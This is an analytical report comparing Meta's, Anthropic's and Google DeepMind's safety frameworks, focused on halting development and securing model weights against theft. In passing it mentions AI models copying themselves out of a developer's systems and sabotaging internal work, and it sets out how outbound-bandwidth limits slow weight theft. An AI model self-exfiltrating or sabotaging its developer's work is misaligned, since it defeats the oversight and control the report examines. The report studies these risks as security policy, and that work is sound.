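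Naming the responsible officers improves accountability, but they are not independent of the decision. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang (Weiss, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, 2026), also runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Expansión, *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos*, 2026). The Director works under him. Employees can report breaches of the framework confidentially, but the reports ultimately go to the same two officers and an internal governance team. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance in general, but Meta gave it no specific part in a decision to halt development.

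Meta is also clearer about who can approve a deployment than about who can restart development. It described a formal decision on deployment, at which either officer may demand more testing or more safeguards, but no equivalent decision for a model still in training. The public might not hear about a halt either, because Meta publishes its preparedness reports when it releases a model, and a halted model may never be released. Meta will send "relevant authorities" a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, "as appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when to send one.

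Meta has not announced a critical rating for any model, so neither version of the procedure appears to have had a public test. Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder posed a high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, but it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as moderate or lower, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

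Meta has come closest to showing restraint by delaying a release. In September 2026, during an industry debate over whether to slow down, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying that every lab has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to set a safe pace for itself. The delay is some evidence that Meta will accept a commercial cost for safety. It is much weaker evidence that Meta would stop development, because the company spent the time on tests and security reviews, and its own definition of development includes testing.

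Wang went a little further in the same debate, calling for strong governance "across training and deployment", with independent oversight of the safety criteria for launching models, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. Version 2.0 gives no outsider that role. Wang defended the Muse delay again in November, after his post about the direction of the industry, which Expansión noted had proposed no specific changes.

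## What did Meta promise about securing the weights?

Stopping development of a dangerous model doesn't protect anyone if someone steals the weights, so Meta also needed to pledge to secure them. In 2025, it set out that pledge in three cells of a table, one for each risk level. For a critical-risk model, Meta promised access "strictly limited to a small number of experts", with protections against "hacking or exfiltration" only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". For a high-risk model, it promised to limit access to "a core research team", with the same protections but without that qualifier. Security for a moderate-risk model would depend on how Meta planned to release it, which makes sense because Meta might publish the weights.

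The exact wording of Meta's promise matters because it may become the standard for judging the company, and a company can hardly breach a promise with no definite content. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, notes that new laws increasingly use these documents for external accountability. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

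### Who could have access

The limit on access is the most concrete part of the critical-tier pledge. It rules out giving the model to Meta's whole engineering staff as a coding assistant or sharing it across product teams. It also leaves a thief fewer people to target.

But Meta didn't say how many experts would have access. Ten people would be a small number at a company with tens of thousands of employees, and arguably so would two hundred. Meta also didn't say what expertise they needed or whether they had to work for Meta. The company planned to bring outside specialists into its threat modelling and testing, so some of the people with access might have been outsiders.

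A bigger gap is that Meta did not say what it meant by "access". Someone who can only query the model could misuse it but would struggle to copy its weights, while a systems administrator might be able to copy the weight files without ever using the model. If Meta counted only the researchers who work with a model, it could keep a very short list and still leave the weights accessible to the people who run its storage systems. A limit on the number of accounts that can read the weight files would have avoided this.

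It is also unclear how much of the sentence the qualifier covers. The qualifier most naturally applies only to the protections against hacking and exfiltration, which leaves the limit on access unconditional. A company seeking leeway could apply it to the whole sentence and argue that restricting access to very few people was commercially impracticable. The narrower reading is better, since "strictly" would mean little if cost could override the limit.

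### What the protections had to prevent

Hacking normally means breaking into a system, and exfiltration also includes copying by an employee or by the model itself, so the two words cover most kinds of deliberate theft. They don't clearly cover an employee who is allowed to open the weights and secretly alters them, for instance by training the model to stop refusing requests when it sees a certain phrase. They also don't fit accidents well, such as an engineer uploading the wrong files to a public site. METR says weight security should prevent unintentional release as well as theft.

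Meta used "to prevent" to describe the purpose of the protections, without promising that they would work. Almost any company could truthfully say it has security protections to prevent hacking, because passwords and firewalls are meant to do that. So even Meta's unqualified promise for high-risk models set no minimum standard.

Best-practice security would clearly have been too weak for some critical models. Meta's first cyber scenario described an attack on a network "protected by state of the art security best practices", and such an attack could take secrets like Meta's own weights. If Meta trained a model that could carry out this attack, best practices would by definition not be enough to stop someone using the model, or the model acting by itself, from stealing the weights. The weights would need stronger protection, which Meta did not promise.

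### Why the more dangerous model got the qualified promise

According to METR, developers' safety policies generally call for stronger security as models become more dangerous. Meta's limits on access follow this pattern, since a small number of experts should be fewer people than a core research team. But its promise about hacking and exfiltration appears to get weaker as models become more dangerous.

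Readers of news coverage could easily have missed the contrast. IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* quoted the qualifier for critical models without comment. Its summary of the high tier mentioned limits on access and efforts to reduce risk but left out the unqualified protections.

Meta may have been more cautious about critical models because it expected more capable thieves to target them. A model that could uniquely enable a biological attack might attract intelligence agencies, and no company can guarantee to keep all of them out. But Meta did not link either tier to a type of thief, and a foreign government might want a high-risk model just as much, for its commercial or military value.

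Alternatively, Meta may have intended the qualifier to be demanding. "Insofar as is technically feasible" can mean "as much as anyone can manage". Meta would then be promising to do everything possible to secure critical models, but only to take some measures for high-risk ones. This reading fits the stricter limit on access in the same sentence, and it is probably the best account of what Meta meant about the technical side. It explains "commercially practicable" less well, because a company promising to do everything possible has no need to mention commerce.

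Meta put its only explicit cost limit on security in the critical tier, possibly for financial reasons. A critical model that Meta has stopped developing and can't release earns nothing, so expensive protection brings no commercial return. But Meta wrote that it would weigh benefits as well as risks for models below the critical threshold, which suggests it meant to keep such trade-offs out of the critical tier.

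Alternatively, Meta's lawyers may have been most careful with the tier that would attract the most attention. Nothing in the framework confirms this or rules it out. A drafting mistake is less likely, because Meta rewrote the security terms for both tiers in 2026 and again attached the qualifier only to critical models.

### Frankness or permission to spend less

9to5Mac's *Meta says its future AI models could have ‘catastrophic outcomes’* treated the qualifier as a frank admission that Meta could only do its best to keep a critical model from getting out, and that its measures might not be enough.

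That is a fair reading of "technically feasible". Attackers find flaws that defenders don't know about, and a promise of perfect security would be false. But to be fully frank, Meta would have had to say how likely failure was. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that a developer should estimate the chance that it can't provide adequate safeguards, and the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. Their essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but this argument doesn't depend on that belief. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, including Meta's, and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept.

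Meta's qualifier has the same gap. The company conceded that it might not be able to prevent theft, but did not say what it would do with a critical model it could not protect. It could have promised to delete the weights, or at least to tell a government about the danger. Meta also listed three areas for further research: evaluations, safeguards in general, and the monitoring of open models after release. It did not list protecting weights separately, which would have been an obvious addition if the qualifier reflected an unsolved technical problem.

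Security measures have to be both technically feasible and commercially practicable, so Meta could turn down a protection on commercial grounds even if everyone agreed it would work. Technical feasibility is much the same for every developer, and independent security specialists can form a view on it. But commercial practicability depends on Meta's budget, its schedule and what its competitors are doing, and outsiders can't see most of that.

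Meta could move a critical model onto separate computers with no connection to any outside network. Engineers know how to build such a system, so the technical condition would not excuse Meta from building it. But the system would need its own hardware, and researchers would have to travel to it and carry their data in by hand, so the commercial condition might excuse Meta.

Meta did not define "commercially practicable". American contract law has a related doctrine, commercial impracticability, which can excuse a party when an unforeseen event makes its obligations drastically harder to perform than both sides had assumed. Higher costs or lost profits are not usually enough. If Meta meant something that strict, it would have to spend a great deal before it could use expense as an excuse. Its words could also be read like the looser contract phrase "commercially reasonable efforts", which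 generally lets a company consider its own business interests.

Both comparisons are limited because the framework is not a contract. Under the impracticability doctrine, a court decides whether to excuse a party from an obligation that the contract has already fixed. Meta made the limit part of its obligation, and it decides for itself where the limit falls.

Some limit on security spending is reasonable, since a developer could always hire another guard or add another layer of checks. The problem is that Meta chose a commercial one. If someone used a stolen model in a biological attack, most of the harm would fall on people who are neither Meta's customers nor its shareholders. A company that weighs the cost of security only against its own likely losses will therefore tend to spend too little. Meta could instead have promised to adopt any feasible measure unless its cost was far out of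 proportion to the harm it might prevent.

The qualifier was thus partly frank, but it also allowed Meta to spend less. It doesn't show that Meta intended to do so. A company that cared about its reputation, or about preventing the catastrophe, might well spend more than the pledge required.

### What Meta left unspecified

The most important omission is what kind of attacker Meta meant to protect the weights against. When Meta considered who might misuse its models, it took both state and non-state actors into account and separated people of low and high skill. It made no such distinctions among those who might steal the weights, so nobody could tell whether its protections were meant to stop a lone criminal or an intelligence service.

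Other companies had been more specific by the end of 2025. Among the policies METR compared, Anthropic's listed the kinds of attacker it covered, and Google DeepMind's matched dangerous capabilities to recommended security levels. Microsoft committed to protecting high-risk models "against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". It encrypts the weights and stages simulated thefts, using outside testers where appropriate. Cohere, a Canadian developer, listed controls including multifactor authentication, staff access only when needed, and payments to researchers who report flaws. These are only the companies' own statements, but each includes something an auditor could look for.

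Meta had a decent reason to withhold some details of its defences, since a full description would help an attacker. But it also left out information that would be of almost no use to a thief, such as whether it aims to withstand organised criminals or has an outside firm test its security once a year.

In Seoul, Meta had pledged to invest in safeguards against insiders. Its 2025 table promised protections against exfiltration, which would include copying by an employee, but the only specific measure it named was a limit on who had access. This reduces the number of people who could steal the weights, but it doesn't stop those who still have access from copying them. Meta could have required two people to approve any transfer of the files, or promised to monitor unusual activity by authorised staff.

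Meta did not promise an internal or independent audit of its security. Its list of specialists who could take part in a risk assessment included engineering, product management, compliance and privacy, legal, and policy, but not security. The list was only illustrative, so security staff may have taken part anyway. Meta also did not say how quickly it would restrict access after classifying a model as critical, or how long the restrictions would last.

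Despite these gaps, if Meta was not considering a model for external release, it planned to assess the model's other safeguards in light of "the security measures in place to prevent unauthorized access". This is sensible in principle, because the public can't misuse a model it can't reach. But it let Meta justify weaker safeguards by pointing to its security, for which it had set no public minimum.

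### The 2026 wording

Meta rewrote the terms for both upper tiers in version 2.0. Security for moderate models still depends on how the company deploys them.

| | Critical, 2025 | High, 2025 | Critical, 2026 | High, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "a small number of experts" | "a core research team" | "heightened access controls" | "heightened access controls" |
| Separate mention of security protections | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
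| Threats named | Hacking, exfiltration | Hacking, exfiltration | Tampering, exfiltration | Tampering, exfiltration |
| Officers who oversee the controls | None named | None named | Chief AI Officer and/or Director of Alignment and Risk | None named |
| Limited by feasibility and cost | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Some of the changes are improvements. The controls now explicitly concern access to model weights, so it would be harder for Meta to leave out an administrator who can copy the files. They also cover tampering, which includes an employee altering a model without taking it. For critical models, at least one of two senior officers has to oversee the controls, which gives employees and regulators someone to question if the controls fail. Meta also added security specialists to the list of experts who could take part in a risk assessment.

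The pledge is weaker in other respects. Under the 2025 wording, only a few experts would have access. Meta now promises to "initiate protocols" for heightened access controls, which commits it to starting a process but not to any particular limit on who has access. Meta does not give a baseline for "heightened" and uses the word for both tiers, so it could give a critical model the same access controls as a high-risk one without breaking the commitments in the table.

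The table no longer includes the rule about a small number of experts. The closest remaining wording is "strictly scoping down access to model weights", in the passage on why security conflicts with active development. Meta apparently still expects to keep the group small, but it no longer makes the group's size a separate requirement.

The tiers also now differ more sharply. Meta promises heightened access controls and security protections for high-risk models, but for critical models it mentions only access controls, limited by feasibility and cost. Read literally, the framework doesn't require any other protection for Meta's most dangerous models, such as encryption or monitoring for unusual transfers. Meta very probably didn't mean this, and it is more natural to assume that a critical model gets every protection a high-risk one does. Meta could have made this clear by stating that each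 tier's measures add to those of the tier below.

The change log's only mention of security is that Meta will have initiated processes "commensurate with the threshold". "Commensurate" implies that protection increases with danger, which the table itself doesn't establish.

Outside the table, Meta now says it has processes to ensure that weight security meets "a baseline of controls" against exfiltration and tampering by insiders and outsiders. It had not named insiders as a threat to the weights in 2025. It does not list the controls or say how strong an attacker they should stop.

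The baseline also applies only to frontier models "we release under this Framework". Published weights need no securing, so the promise matters mainly for models that people use through Meta's own products. A model that Meta judges too dangerous to release and keeps for internal research falls outside the promise's literal terms. Meta would presumably protect such a model at least as well as the ones it offers to the public, but its only general promise about weight security does not plainly cover the models whose theft would be worst.

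Meta relies on this security more than its brief description suggests. When it tests the safeguards on a closed model, it considers an attacker who uses Meta's interface and tries to trick the model into giving dangerous answers. It considers attackers who can retrain the model only if it plans to publish the weights or sell a fine-tuning service. But someone who stole a closed model could retrain it too, so a good test result holds only if nobody has taken the weights. The tests leave out theft even though Meta's definition of critical biological risk takes it into account.

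The timing is somewhat clearer than before. Meta writes that if a model reaches an operational threshold, mitigations "would be required throughout the model lifecycle". Since the table lists security measures as "security mitigations", this could mean that protection must begin as soon as tests show a problem. But elsewhere Meta requires the measures for each tier only before it considers deployment. Meta sets no deadline in either passage.

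Meta has also not settled what to do about a model that copies itself outside Meta's systems. It describes "self-exfiltration during evaluation or deployment" as one way people could lose the ability to contain an AI system, but puts this among the emerging risks it is still exploring because it thinks the available tests are too immature. Restricting which employees can open the weight files would not necessarily stop a model that found a flaw in the system running it. It is unclear whether such a model would count as an "internal threat actor" under the baseline.

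Version 2.0 makes it slightly more likely that the public would hear about the theft of a model. Meta says it will update a model's preparedness report after a major incident involving the model, and theft of the weights should count as one. It also promises to report critical incidents "as appropriate", without saying to whom. But Meta publishes preparedness reports only for models it releases, so a critical model it had not released might have no report to update.

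## What does Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard require?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, named the attackers that its weight security should withstand, while Meta never did. Anthropic did this in its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy like Meta's framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) specified which models needed the standard, which attackers it should stop, and what would happen if the security wasn't ready. Anthropic removed most of those rules from the policy in February 2026 but promised to keep the protections.

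### Which models needed the standard

In 2025, every Claude model started under ASL-2, a baseline that should stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic would apply stronger safeguards when a model reached a "capability threshold", an ability the company had specified in advance.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards in the 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 security and ASL-3 deployment measures |
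| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company has contained the risks from models pursuing goals of their own |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 security and deployment measures (expected) |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security |

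ASL-4 security would protect weights against states, but Anthropic had not yet written that standard. To assess the CBRN-3 threshold, Anthropic compared what attackers could do given full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023, so a competitor's newer model could not make a Claude model look harmless.

Anthropic set no threshold for hacking. It listed cyber operations only as an ability to keep assessing, and said they might not need stronger safeguards, for example because defenders could use the same skills. So a model that was very good at breaking into networks but mediocre at biology and AI research could have stayed under ASL-2.

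The burden of proof was stricter because Anthropic had to show that a model was well below each threshold, or else treat it as having crossed that threshold. Its testers had to assume that someone might steal the weights, so they tested versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse. They also left some margin in case a thief improved a stolen copy in the months after the tests.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 under this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release, explains that the company had not determined whether the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached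 the threshold, so it activated the standard as a precaution and kept the option of returning to ASL-2.

### Which thieves it should stop

Under the standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It then listed the attackers.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
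| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build novel attacks from unknown software flaws |
| Corporate espionage teams | Employees who have access to systems that process weights, or who can request it |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Employees working for a state |
| Other employees | |

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard comes closest to SL3 on the RAND scale, although SL3 also covers insiders whom Anthropic's standard excludes. Anthropic cited RAND's study as guidance but did not assign its standard a RAND level.

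Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make those attackers much more dangerous. That is plausible for biological weapons, since a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that mainly helps beginners. But this reasoning covers only the state's own use of the weights. A state might steal them for their commercial value and then guard them badly, or pass a copy to an armed group it supports.

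### The insider change of May 2025

Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it released Opus 4. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who were both highly sophisticated and under a state's control. Version 2.2 excludes sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders separately, so an employee who fits either description now falls outside the standard. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

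The footnote defines sophistication by access, not skill. An insider is "sophisticated" if they have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and "basic" otherwise. An engineer with no hacking experience is therefore sophisticated if she can request time on the servers that run the model, while an expert hacker in the accounts department is basic. After the change, Anthropic's promise to stop theft by employees no longer covered sophisticated insiders, who are best placed to steal the weights.

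Given the timing, readers may suspect that Anthropic lowered the standard to a level it could meet before the launch. In the policy's change log, Anthropic gave a different explanation, with a separate argument for each threshold. For CBRN-3, it worried about many people getting a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's defences) than through theft. It added that too few employees could steal a model to significantly affect the risk.

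The number of possible thieves matters less than that suggests, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic also cannot recall leaked weights, whereas it can patch a jailbreak once it finds one. In its activation report, Anthropic says stolen weights would give attackers the persistent, unrestricted access it fears most. Anthropic's stronger argument is that the remaining risk may be small if only a few people can reach the weights and almost none of them would want to publish a model that can teach people to make weapons.

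Anthropic argued that the dangers at the AI R&D-4 threshold mostly involve AI systems sabotaging work inside the company and generally do not depend on theft. If so, it is odd that the threshold triggered a standard whose stated purpose is to prevent theft. The most charitable explanation is that many of the standard's controls, such as code review and restricted permissions, also make sabotage harder.

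The footnote doesn't make clear whether the standard covers staff at cloud companies, who may have physical access to the machines that run a model but no authority to open its weights. If "access" means authorised access, they are basic insiders and Anthropic has to guard against them, but if it includes physical access, they fall outside the standard. The first reading fits better with Anthropic's requirement that its hosting partners have their own protections against insiders.

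Anthropic did more than it had promised. It requires a second person's approval before any employee can access the weights, which helps defend against the insiders it had excluded from the standard. It also promised to keep strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. Excluding a group meant that Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop that group, not that it would ignore a theft.

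### What Anthropic had to demonstrate

To meet the standard under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to model the threats, adopt controls in line with recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and document how partners that host its models would meet the same requirements. Staff would set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would then decide whether the evidence was enough and inform the board. The two officers had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

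For its threat model, Anthropic identified six routes to the weights:

- compromised employee laptops and phones
- tampered software or equipment from suppliers
- physical break-ins, or coercion of staff
- weaknesses in cloud systems
- an attacker with limited permissions gaining wider ones
- the transfer of the files out of the company

Outside consultants checked the list, and testers staged attacks to find gaps in it. By the time Anthropic released Opus 4, it had added more than 100 controls to those it already used under ASL-2.

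Two-party control is the most direct protection for the weights. An employee who needs to access them must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still has to deceive or recruit somebody else, and security staff can examine a record of the requests.

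Other measures make it harder for attackers to get that far. Company laptops block programs that are not on an approved list, which stops less sophisticated malware. Engineers must cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code so others can verify who made them, and some changes need additional reviews. Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time but also gives the model a small role in its own security.

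Anthropic collects security logs centrally, generates automatic alerts for unusual activity, and sets traps for intruders. In non-binding plans published in October 2024, it mentioned fake model weights as one such trap. No one has a legitimate reason to open a fake file, so any attempt is a strong sign of an attack. The plans also included research tools that would let staff work without direct access to the weights.

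The standard let Anthropic depart from this list, because it said only that Anthropic "expected" to use a combination of encryption, physical security, monitoring and other measures. The clearest number was that Anthropic expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. When it activated the standard, 5.2% did.

The wording on audits was weaker still, requiring Anthropic to "develop plans" to audit the design and operation of its security and report the findings to management. Anthropic expected these audits to include independent checks of the threat model, sampling of whether controls worked in practice, and attacks by well-known outside experts. In the activation report, it disclosed that outside auditors had already reviewed its initial ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements, but it did not publish their findings. Anthropic also held several recognised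 security certifications, some of which required audits. Such certifications show that a company runs an orderly security programme, but they do not test whether a particular criminal group could steal the weights.

Models often run on other companies' computers, so a partner with weak security could undo these protections. Anthropic required partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, separation from other customers' systems, audit logs and simulated attacks.

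### How a limit on outbound data slows theft

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its model weights, a measure it described as unusual and experimental. These egress bandwidth controls slow theft because a thief who wants to run the model elsewhere has to move all of the weight files.

The time needed to steal a model's weights is the size of the files divided by the transfer rate. Anthropic did not disclose either number, so the figures here are assumptions. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection out of the data centre carries 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second, copying them takes about 27 minutes. If Anthropic cut the permitted rate to 10 megabits a second, a thousandth as much, the same theft would take about 18.5 days.

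| Assumed outbound rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 9.3 days |

The last column assumes that the thief shrinks the files by storing each weight less precisely, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. A security team could easily miss a half-hour transfer. It is much more likely to notice one that uses the whole allowance day and night for more than a week, and it can then cut the connection. The limit need not affect ordinary customers much, because text is tiny compared with weights. Even 10 megabits a second can carry roughly 200,000 English words every second.

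A network limit only delays theft, so it does little unless someone is monitoring the traffic. A thief could use just a tenth of the allowance to blend in with normal traffic, which would make the 2-terabyte theft take about six months. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive. Engineers have to send weights to other data centres to run the model there, so the system needs exceptions, and an attacker will look for them.

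Anthropic called its controls preliminary in May 2025. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies they were not yet that low. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its remaining tasks. It wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

### What should have happened if security was not ready

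Under the 2025 policy, inadequate security could stop Anthropic from training new models. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, the company would look for a temporary measure that gave the same assurance. Its example was storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights".

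Until the standard was in place, Anthropic would also not train any other model at least as capable as the one it couldn't protect. It would compare models during training using "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model matched the unprotected one, Anthropic would pause training until it had implemented ASL-3 security and established that it was enough for the new model.

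Anthropic's policy required the ASL-3 security standard for further training, but not the deployment standard. This makes sense because someone could steal an unreleased model even though the public can't use it. The requirement also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to invest in security early, since neglecting it could delay the next model.

Under the rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether security was adequate, and Anthropic expected deletion would rarely be necessary. A footnote let the company lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Opus 4 doesn't seem to have tested the rule, because Anthropic had prepared the ASL-3 controls before establishing that it needed them.

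### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of this structure. Four smaller updates followed, most recently *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's policy still uses ASL-3 to describe existing protections. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" those protections. It may change the details if the measures remain at least as strong, and it will publish updates. The policy no longer includes the four criteria, the list of attackers or the footnote on insiders. Anthropic explained that lists of required controls had proved too rigid for future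 capability levels, and that it now prefers to ask what argument a developer should make about risk and which attackers that argument should address.

The phrase "maintain or improve" has some value because it stops Anthropic from openly weakening its measures. But a reader now has to compare any new measures with the 2025 documents to judge whether they are as strong as the old ones.

The change is greater for more dangerous models. In 2025, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, aimed at state-level thieves, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. In version 3.4 of its policy, it still thinks the industry would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at a similar threshold, and for models that could help create novel biological weapons, but it doesn't promise to reach that level itself. For novel weapons, it will apply protections at least as strong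 as ASL-3. For automated research, it will fund ambitious "moonshot" security projects and keep comprehensive logs of its internal AI development. Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had begun two such projects by April. The policy describes roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

The recommendations do cover the excluded insiders. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, developers should be able to stop even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. In the blog commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi welcomed both this recommendation and the reference to SL4. The recommendation is more ambitious about insiders than the 2025 footnote, but Anthropic has not committed to following it unilaterally.

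Anthropic has also replaced its rule on pausing, so the policy no longer requires it to delete weights it can't protect or to stop training comparable models. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving AI that could automate research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

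Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which may be when a pause matters most. Version 3.1 made it clearer that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This statement of intent does not bind the company as the 2025 rule did.

Anthropic's reason is that safety depends on all developers. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a stronger argument against pausing alone than against securing weights alone, because a company's security protects its own model from theft whatever its competitors do, and poor security could let a careless competitor catch up. The best reply is that when another company has an equally capable model, a thief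 who can't get Anthropic's weights may steal that company's instead, so very expensive security at Anthropic might prevent little harm. This reply doesn't apply when Anthropic's model is the most capable.

### Weight security in the risk reports

Anthropic now describes its protections in Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of these, came out in February and includes an appendix on weight security and notable controls. Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, had ASL-3 protections, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 was the most capable model with only ASL-2 protections. Anthropic rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It also considered whether a model might copy itself out of the company's systems,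 which the 2025 list of potential thieves did not cover.

Anthropic published another Risk Report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog rud.is, hacking ability was the biggest cause of changes throughout the report, including in the appendix on weight security. Yet Anthropic's policy still has no threshold for hacking ability. The 2025 ASL-3 standard assumed that only about ten non-state groups could build novel attacks from unknown software flaws. If AI gives that ability to many more groups, Anthropic has to defend against them too, or the standard will exclude a growing share of the thieves it was designed to stop.

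The reports also revealed a failure in the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, until the company closed the gap in April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The gap was in the deployment half of ASL-3, so it is not evidence that anyone could have stolen the weights. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) was nevertheless slightly reassured by the August report, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information that it did not have to reveal.

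## What do Google DeepMind's security levels require?

Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops the Gemini models, uses the RAND scale to set its targets for weight security. On 4 February 2025, a day after the date on Meta's framework, it published a version of its safety policy that recommended a RAND level for each of five dangerous capabilities. Like Meta's framework, this version came out before the Paris summit, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Google DeepMind called the levels recommendations and said that whether it followed the policy might depend on what other developers did.

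### The 2024 ladder

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, introduced the Critical Capability Level (CCL), the level of ability at which a model may pose heightened risk unless its developer takes extra precautions. It also set out the company's own scale of security levels.

| Level in 2024 | Main protection | RAND level it roughly matched |
|---|---|---|
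| 0: Status quo | Standard industry controls, such as multi-factor authentication | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the raw files of the most valuable models | 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can open the raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Staff can reach models only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations that log their activity | 4 |
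| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot read the weights, even with a colleague's approval, and specialised hardware protects them | 5 |

Most of these security levels describe something an auditor could check, such as whether an engineer outside the core team can copy a weight file without anyone else's approval. But Google DeepMind had not yet decided which level each capability required, and left that to a later version of its framework.

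Google DeepMind was clearer about timing. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It would design the tests to give warning at least one such interval before a model reached a CCL. If the right protections were not ready by then, it would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as more precise testing, so that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. The protection was meant to be in place before the dangerous ability appeared, whereas Meta's tier-specific measures depended on first finding that a model was dangerous.

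### Five capabilities and their levels

In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced this set of security levels with RAND's. The names and security levels below are quoted exactly, and the descriptions are shortened. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Critical capability level | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
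|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Help a poorly resourced attacker with scientific protocols, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | RAND SL 2 |
| Cyber autonomy level 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete cyberattacks on weakly defended organisations | RAND SL 2 |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more | RAND SL 2 |
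| Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1 | Substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | RAND SL 3 |
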